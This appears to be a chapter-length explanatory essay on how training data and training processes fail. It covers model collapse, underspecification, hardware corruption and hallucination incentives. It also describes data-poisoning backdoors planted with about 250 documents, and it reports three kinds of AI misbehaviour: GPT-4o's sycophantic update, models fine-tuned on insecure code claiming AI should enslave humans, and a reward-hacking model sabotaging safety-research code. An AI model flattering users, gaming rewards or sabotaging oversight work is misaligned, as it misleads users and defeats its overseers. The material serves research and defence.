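A team that does not know where its training data came from cannot tell whether it may lawfully use the data, whether the data include its test cases, or whether a person or a model produced them. The last question matters more as models generate more of the web text that developers collect for training.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes *model collapse*, the degradation of successive models trained on their predecessors' output. Rare kinds of content disappear first. Later, the output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

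Sampling alone is enough to cause this. Suppose a fact appears in a fraction $q$ of documents, and a model that reproduces all frequencies exactly generates $M$ documents to train the next one. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

$$(1-q)^M$$

If a fact appears in a fraction $q = 1/1000$ of one model's outputs, and the next model is trained on $M = 1000$ independently sampled outputs, there is about a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, the next model has no example of the fact and cannot pass it on. Real models add further errors because they do not exactly reproduce the frequencies in their training data.

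The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model, by repeatedly fine-tuning it on text that the previous version had generated from Wikipedia passages. When they kept none of the original text, the models still learned part of the task but did worse than the model trained on real data. The models also began to produce text that the first model would almost never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

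Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not usually throw away old data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, then had each model write a new set of stories to train the next. Error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. Larger data sets did not fully explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large but entirely synthetic set still got worse, though more slowly.

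A simple linear model shows why. Let $e$ be the first model's error beyond unavoidable noise. If each batch of data replaces the last, every generation adds a fresh error of the same size, and after $n$ generations the total is $ne$. If the batches accumulate, batch $i$ is only one part in $i$ of the data. Its noise shifts the fit by a factor of $1/i$ and adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error:

$$e\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e \approx 1.64\,e$$

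After 100 generations, the error is $100e$ with replacement and at most about $1.63e$ with accumulation. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes that accumulation avoids collapse even though the original data's share shrinks towards zero.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if error stays bounded, whereas Shumailov and colleagues say it begins when rare content disappears. A model can therefore avoid collapse under the first definition but not the second. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. Their language experiment also did not begin with human writing, because the "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

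Mixing in real data therefore prevents runaway deterioration but does not make synthetic data harmless. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating synthetic data alongside real data produces a worse final model than training on real data alone. According to the statistical analysis in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), staying close to the original distribution requires exponentially less synthetic data than real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that models still collapse within a few generations when developers add too little fresh real data.

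To control the share of real data, a developer has to know which data are real. *Provenance records* list where each item came from, who or what produced it, and what people and programs did to it afterwards. They cannot establish that the values are correct. At the bank with the false zeros, a perfect record would have listed the right database and the conversion script. The zeros would still have been false, but the record would have helped an investigator find the script. Such records are also hard to complete for web-scale data. One practitioner working on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, spoke of the "impossibility of knowing what is legal data".

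### Deliberate tampering

*Data poisoning* means deliberately adding harmful examples to training data. An attacker may use it to plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave when a trigger appears in its input and behave normally otherwise. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, and therefore that larger models, which train on more text, would be harder to poison.

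Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were designed to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

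With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Their share of the data fell steeply as the models grew:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
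| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, an attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent of the data would have to plant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

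The largest of these models is small by current standards, and the backdoors were simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive realistic post-training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines a different attack, in which planted public comments make a model favour one name over another. Instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, left about 40 percent of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 percent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. This is encouraging, but a backdoor that ordinary text never triggers may be harder to remove by training than a general preference.

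The near-constant number applies to planting a specific behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked instead how much corrupted text damages a model's general ability to predict clean text. They found that the damage $\Delta$ grows roughly as a power of the corrupted share $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained. A measurement of overall quality could easily miss a backdoor that takes up 0.00016 percent of the data.

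Ordinary tests miss a backdoor planted through poisoned data because they do not contain its trigger. Developers can use trusted sources and protect files from alteration in transit, but much training text comes from public web pages that anyone can write. An accurate provenance record would give a poisoned page's address but would not show that the page was poisoned. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. Still, the defender may have to find 420,000 poisoned tokens among 260 billion without knowing the trigger.

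### When faulty data become the reference

Developers often try to catch bad data after release by monitoring what goes into the model. In the review by Gopinath and colleagues, runtime monitoring was the largest group of methods, while only three of the 27 studies dealt with the integrity of training data or model updates. Controls on data before and during training were poorly connected to monitoring during use, and no study covered a system's whole life cycle.

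This gap matters because monitors often check new inputs by comparing them with the training data. At the bank, the false zeros made zero months in a job a familiar value, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar values would not have flagged the first person who really had just started a job.

Gopinath and colleagues pieced this pattern together from separate studies, and none of the 27 demonstrates the whole pattern. One simulation of an aircraft's hydraulic system shows the first part. As faulty sensor readings entered successive rounds of training, the share of real problems the model detected fell from 91.1 to 78.3 percent. The review covers systems such as vehicles and industrial sensors and has little evidence on language models or agents.

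The practitioner interviews suggest an organisational reason for the gap. Different teams were responsible for the data sources, the models and the checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole process, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Someone with that responsibility could compare the data with a source that had not gone through the same stages. At the bank, checking a few dozen zeros against the original application forms would have shown that the applicants had left the field blank.

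## Models that pass the same tests but behave differently

Even accurate training data can fail to determine which rule a model learns. Suppose a warehouse wants a camera system to sort mugs from bowls. In its training photographs, every mug is glazed, every bowl is unglazed, and all the labels are right. A rule based on shape and a rule based on surface texture both score 100 percent. Then the warehouse takes on a new supplier, and 200 of the next 1,000 items are glazed bowls or unglazed mugs. The texture rule missorts all 200, while the shape rule makes no errors.

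The two rules agree on every photograph from the old stock, so they would still tie if the test included a million more photographs from that stock.

### A set of equally good models

Let $\widehat{\text{err}}(f)$ be the error of a model $f$ on the test set, $f_0$ a reference model that performs well enough, and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) collects all the models of a given class $\mathcal{F}$ that do about as well as the reference:

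$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \widehat{\text{err}}(f) \le \widehat{\text{err}}(f_0) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Statisticians call this the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return two members of the set, $f$ and $g$, that often disagree on some other collection of inputs $Q$ that people care about:

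$$P_{x \sim Q}\big[f(x) \neq g(x)\big] \ge \delta$$

At the warehouse, $\epsilon$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.2. The definition needs the words "can return" because a flexible class of functions always contains one that matches the test set and gives absurd outputs on all other inputs. Such a function is harmless if training would never find it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) therefore apply the term to the whole procedure that produces a model.

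Underspecification differs from overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples, such as a scratch on one mug. An overfitted model does badly on held-out photographs, so an ordinary test reveals the problem. Underspecification also differs from biased data, which would probably make every retrained model give the same wrong answers.

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but not in general, as the texture rule does. Underspecification makes this possible, since the test score doesn't penalize the shortcut. But sometimes the shortcut scores higher than the intended rule. If a few photographs hid the mug's handle, the texture rule would beat the shape rule on the test, and a better training algorithm would only find the texture rule more reliably. The warehouse would then need different photographs,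 because choosing more carefully among equally good models would not help. D'Amour and colleagues treat this kind of case as a separate, structural failure.

### Changing only the random seed

Training a neural network usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. A *random seed* is the number that determines both. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so comparing models that differ only in their seed is a clean test for underspecification.

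D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about half a point on the ordinary photographs and about ten points on the pixelated ones.

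They also found that language models with similar test scores can behave differently. BERT is a language model that developers pretrain on a large body of text and then *fine-tune*, or train further, for a particular task. Versions with different seeds scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a standard test of judging how similar two sentences are. But the correlation between each version's judgements and the share of women in various occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that chose a version by its test score would not know whether its gender stereotype was weak or strong.

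### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models in the same way, using positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any visible difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

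The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues report that the models reached 0.995 on held-out images from the same sources but only 0.70 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish images, where positive and negative cases came from the same region, hardly helped. Those models reached 0.992 on held-out Spanish images and 0.76 on the American and online ones. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

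Technicians place a letter in an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of the letter varied between sources. The researchers took one positive and one negative image and swapped the letters. The model's estimate of the negative patient's chance of having COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, at most 4 of 1,000 swaps had as large an effect. The estimate for the positive patient fell only to about 99 percent, so the letter was not the only cue.

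Even the 0.70 may overstate how well the models detect disease. They could also have used the patient's sex and position or the direction of the X-ray beam, which a network can recognise at a new hospital as well as at the old one. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease.

This is only partly a case of underspecification. Some people with COVID-19 have clear lungs, so a model that looked only for disease could hardly have reached 0.995. Using the shortcut raised the test score, and retraining with new seeds would probably have produced models that used it too. Better data can remove at least some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. It found them in COVIDx, an early collection by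 computer scientists, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals.

### The argument from test accuracy

People who trust a model because of its test score are relying on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The model is right on 95 percent of held-out cases.
2. Those cases are a fair sample of the source that the training data came from, so the model will be right on about 95 percent of further cases from that source.
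3. A model that does this well has learned the rule that makes the answers right.
4. That rule still holds in the conditions of use.
5. So the model will be about as accurate in use.

Underspecification makes the third premise false. In the warehouse example, the first two premises are true of the texture rule (with 100 percent in place of 95), and shape still distinguishes mugs from bowls after the new supplier arrives. The argument fails only because one could not tell from a perfect score which rule the model had learned.

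The third premise is unnecessary for average accuracy if the live cases come from exactly the same source as the test cases, which is why held-out tests are worth running. But conditions rarely stay the same, and an average doesn't show who gets the wrong answer. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85 percent and varied by only about a quarter of a point, yet two versions gave different answers to about one question in nineteen on average. If the questions were loan applications, choosing one version over another would change the outcome for about 5 percent of applicants.

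### Do pretraining and scale narrow the choice?

A better defence is that modern training makes the third premise true. A model trained from scratch on the warehouse's photographs has no other source of information about mugs. A large pretrained model has already learned from pictures that include glazed bowls, which should make it less likely to adopt the texture rule.

There is some evidence for this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025), which compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions grew less alike early in training, then became more alike again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. They differed most on rare words and on words that carry content, which is a worry because hidden differences tend to matter in unusual cases.

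Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that pretraining can itself be underspecified. They pretrained 278 small models, identical except for the seed, on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, estimating the angle between two lines that join cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The final test mixed cities from both regions.

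All the models finished pretraining with losses within 5 percent of one another, and the median model later got 89 percent of same-region questions right. Accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Choosing a model by its pretraining loss would not have helped much, because the 27 models with the lowest loss included only 2 of the 15 that did best on mixed questions.

Another of their experiments is relevant to what Fehlauer and colleagues measured. When a weak model learned to imitate a strong one's outputs, the two agreed more often on ordinary text, but the weak model still failed on mixed questions. Two models can therefore become more alike on ordinary text and still generalise differently. Training the weak model to copy the strong model's internal representation of the cities did help. Copying representations also helped in real language models with 160 and 410 million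 parameters, which are very small by current standards.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) states that in medicine too, pretrained image models perform better and need fewer examples but do not solve shortcut learning. Its test case is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. A model can score well by finding the drain, but this is useless for patients who have not been diagnosed yet. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) warns that adding text can worsen the problem, because a hospital's images and written reports may both contain traces of where they came from.

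If larger models converge, they may converge on the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if both models are generally accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities rise, even after allowing for agreement by chance. These studies compare different models rather than versions of one model trained with different random seeds, but they are evidence against the idea that models that converge must converge on the right rule.

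Scale seems to reduce differences in ordinary behaviour, but there is little reason to think it removes them in unusual cases. Direct evidence on the largest models is scarce. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning these models is expensive. Pretraining one of them fifty times would cost far more.

### Finding the differences before release

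A team that can retrain its model a few times can check directly whether the resulting models disagree. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small number of models is enough to estimate well how much equally good models disagree, if the training data is varied as well as the model. In one case, the estimate from a small set closely matched the result from about 2 million models. These experiments used models far simpler than a language model.

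The comparison needs no labels. In a task with two possible answers, one of the models must be wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of cases and are both wrong on a share $b$, then

$$\text{err}(f) + \text{err}(g) = d + 2b$$

and so their average error is at least $d/2$. The method misses every mistake in $b$. In Zhou and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, $d$ was about 5 percent and $b$ about 12 percent, so comparing two versions would have revealed only about a sixth of each one's mistakes. Errors that grow more alike make the method weaker still.

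*Stress tests* check for a particular weakness. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: scoring subgroups separately, testing on altered or unfamiliar data such as pixelated photographs, and changing one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. A stress test can be small. Fifty glazed bowls would have been enough to tell the two rules at the warehouse apart, but someone would have had to think of testing glazed bowls.

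Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other data sets. The largest OPT model scored 96 percent on data like its training data, 86 percent on one of the other sets, and 50 percent, no better than guessing, on another. The researchers also removed the part of each score that performance on familiar data could predict, and the remainders for two test sets were sometimes positively and sometimes negatively correlated, with no pattern across models. They studied only one task and models that are now old, but the result is a good reason to use several stress tests.

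It is also risky to train a model from many seeds and keep the one that does best on a stress test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often small image models provably keep the same answer when the picture changes slightly. For handwritten digits, a seed's result on one test set predicted its result on another almost perfectly. For pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31.

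*Attribution methods* estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. DeGrave and colleagues used them to make maps of the X-rays, and these maps often highlighted the letter markers and the edges of the picture. Some maps also highlighted the lungs, and anyone who saw only those maps would have felt reassured. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that equally good models often produce conflicting attributions, but a conflict does not prove that the models work differently inside (*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, 2026). Attribution is best used to suggest which features to test.

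Researchers can test whether a model relies on a feature by using a *counterfactual input*, which is the same case with only that feature changed, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the letters. *RoentMod* (2025) does this with a tool that adds a sign of disease to a real X-ray. If adding one disease raises a model's score for a different one, the model may be relying on how often the two occur together. The paper's experiments suggest that leading diagnostic models use such shortcuts. But an edit can change more than the intended feature, so DeGrave and colleagues compared their swapped letters with random patches.

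## Faults in the training process

Comparing models trained from different random seeds assumes that the computer carried out each training run correctly and that training rewarded what the developers wanted. Either assumption can fail even when the data and the goal look sound. A *computation fault* is a defective chip or a bug in the training code that updates the model's parameters incorrectly. An *incentive fault* is a scoring rule or reward that favours the wrong behaviour, even though every calculation is right. A *generalisation fault* occurs when training on a narrow task also changes how the model behaves elsewhere.

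### Wrong numbers without a warning

Developers train a language model by repeating one step many times. The model processes a batch of text, and the software computes the *gradient*, which measures how much and in which direction each parameter affects the loss. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Thousands of GPUs, the chips that do this arithmetic, share the work and pool their gradients. *Silent data corruption* occurs when a chip returns a wrong number and nothing signals an error.

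The damage a fault does depends partly on which bit it flips. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its fraction. If a fault flips the last fraction bit of 3.14, the value changes by about half a percent. If it flips one of the middle exponent bits, 3.14 becomes 804. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao flipped single bits while training a small language model, and only flips in the exponent bits had a measurable effect. Error-correcting codes protect numbers in memory, but they don't detect mistakes a chip makes while calculating.

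*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs, 54 to software bugs and 6 to silent data corruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 37 of 678 interruptions in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs to corruption and other numerical problems. All 37 came from seven machines, but finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

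Counts of interruptions miss any corruption that nobody noticed, so ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, checked calculations during training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Google similarly wrote in *Gemini* (2023) that it expected corruption to affect training every week or two.

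Most silent data corruption seems to do little harm. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of such corruption. In pretraining, the loss curves matched while the parameters drifted apart. After fine-tuning, most models from the faulty machines were about as accurate as the healthy machine's model, and their answers differed from its answers no more than those of a model trained with a different random seed. But on one faulty machine the loss rose sharply near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model scored zero on a reading test where the healthy machine's model scored 91 percent.

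*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated lasting GPU defects in 7,664 training runs. In 57 to 76 percent of them, the final model predicted text as well as usual. Some of the others produced a worse model without triggering an alarm, and a few models with near-normal loss still did worse on language tests. The largest model had only 355 million parameters, so these percentages may not apply to current models.

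### Checksums and replay

The usual alarm is triggered when a result is infinite or "not a number" (the value a computer returns for operations such as zero divided by zero), but it misses most corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated defects in a data-centre GPU, and only 1 percent of the corrupted results were infinite or "not a number". A wrong number can still lead to an infinite one later, but such alarms also missed most of ByteDance's 18 incidents.

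A *checksum* tests a calculation by computing a total in two ways. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying the first matrix by the row sums of the second, 11 and 15, should give the same totals, and it does: $1\times11+2\times15=41$ and $3\times11+4\times15=93$. If a faulty chip had returned 54 instead of 50, the second row would have added up to 97, and the mismatch would have revealed the error. For large matrices, this check takes far less computation than the multiplication.

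Training uses low-precision numbers, so rounding can make the two checksum totals differ even on a healthy chip. A strict check then raises many false alarms, while a lenient one misses real faults. Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable on their faulty machines. Altenbernd and colleagues add that checksums do not extend easily to the non-linear parts of a model.

*Replay* avoids the rounding problem by repeating the same calculation and comparing the results bit by bit. It requires *deterministic* training, in which the same inputs always give the same output on healthy hardware. When training *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google replayed any step with suspicious measurements and compared each chip's intermediate results to locate the fault. It replayed about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those replays revealed corruption, so it found corruption in about one step in 6,700. ByteDance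 combined the two methods. Its software flagged suspicious calculations using checks that needed little computation, such as checksums, and verified those calculations when the GPUs were idle. This slowed training by less than 1 percent.

A team can also repair the damage by redoing the last training step. Altenbernd and colleagues did this whenever the size of the parameter updates jumped suddenly. The loss returned to normal, and training slowed by about 1 percent. However, they switched off the simulated fault during the second attempt, and a real chip might fail again.

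Testing the chips before training is less effective. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, put the detection rate of such tools at about 70 percent. The two figures may cover different tests, and Zheng and colleagues studied only 23 defective GPUs. Still, some defects appear only with particular data, and about 40 percent of the cases surfaced around a year after installation, when a test on arrival could not have caught any defect that developed later.

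### Bugs that leave training running

Faulty hardware can cause a strange loss curve, though engineers usually suspect the code first. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs that ByteDance started from the same saved model. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two, and several later runs spiked at different steps. A bug in the code would normally have caused a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers looked for a faulty GPU and found one.

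Silent bugs can be just as hard to notice. Suppose the software splits a batch into a short text of 10 tokens, with an average loss of 4, and a long one of 90 tokens, with an average loss of 2. The average loss per token is 2.2. If the software averages the two averages instead, it gets 3.0, and each token in the short text counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. Training runs normally and the loss goes down, but the model learns too much from short texts.

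A silent bug makes a program produce wrong results without the error message that a crash often leaves. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that there is no universal test for silent bugs because the right result depends on what the code is meant to do.

An *invariant check* tests during training whether a condition that should always hold does hold. For example, splitting a batch differently should leave the gradient unchanged apart from rounding, and checking this would have exposed the averaging bug. Copies of the same parameters on different GPUs should also stay identical. A tool called TrainCheck infers such rules automatically and checks them during training, according to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026). If it inferred its rules from a run that already had the bug, it could treat the bug as normal.

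Engineers can compare two versions of the same training process. *TTrace* (2025) compares intermediate results from training on many GPUs with those from a trusted version on one device. It detected 14 silent bugs in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, three of them new. This comparison would miss a mistake that both versions share.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

None of these checks can find an incentive fault, because replaying a training step would produce the same update. Such a fault may partly explain *hallucinations*, the confident false statements that language models make. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing both reward language models for guessing when they are uncertain.

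"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that errors begin in pretraining. A model that cannot distinguish a true statement from a false one will sometimes produce the false one. For example, it may get an obscure person's birthday wrong because no general pattern reveals the date. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing scores better on average.

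Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right. A guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, a guess earns

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

With a one-point penalty, the same guess has an expected score of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so abstaining is better. In general, guessing is better than abstaining only if $p$ is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is one half for a one-point penalty and three quarters for a three-point penalty.

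OpenAI's 2025 results for two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The o4-mini model ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Both models are old, and SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so the error rates are weak evidence of how current systems perform in everyday use. Penalizing wrong answers also has a drawback, because a model that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat both models. The size of the penalty therefore has to reflect how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with no answer.

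One objection to the argument is that a public test does not change a model's parameters, so it can cause hallucination only if developers choose between versions by their test scores or train on rewards that work the same way. Both practices are plausible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the models developers use to score answers in training can give higher scores to long and confident ones.

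*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also summarises rival explanations. One is a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. However, a model can fail to match the truth by abstaining, which does not mislead anyone. Another explanation is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches models to agree at the expense of truth. The same paper cites evidence that larger models can judge their own uncertainty reasonably well on some kinds of question. If so, many hallucinations are avoidable, and Kalai and colleagues are right that better scoring would help, though it probably would not fix a model that is confidently wrong.

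A team can catch this fault during training by recording right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each saved version of the model. If accuracy rises by two points while wrong answers rise by twenty, the model is learning to guess.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its answers were aimed at pleasing people at the expense of being good answers. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

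OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback", an explanation that Willison quoted and called "relatively thin" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

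Giving user approval more weight in the total reward can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Take a hypothetical case in which the honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10 percent of the total, the honest answer scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. If approval makes up 40 percent, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering answer scores higher whenever approval makes up more than a third of the total.

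Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

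The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to get better ratings of the same kind. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in such a trial. The testers' judgement did not depend on those ratings, so it deserved more weight than OpenAI gave it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

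OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, so the new reward may not have been the main cause. A team could check by training versions of the model with and without each change and comparing their behaviour. Plotting each reward separately during training would also help, because a rising total can hide a fall in the main reward. In the invented example, the switch to flattery raises the total from 0.68 to 0.72 while the main reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

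### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in situations that have little to do with that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

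When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone did not explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who secretly harms the user, and that it then acted the same way in other situations. In support of this, OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that such models had an internal pattern linked to a "toxic persona". They also reported that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the change.

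Learning to cheat on training tasks is a more realistic cause of misalignment than deliberate training on hidden security flaws. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs.

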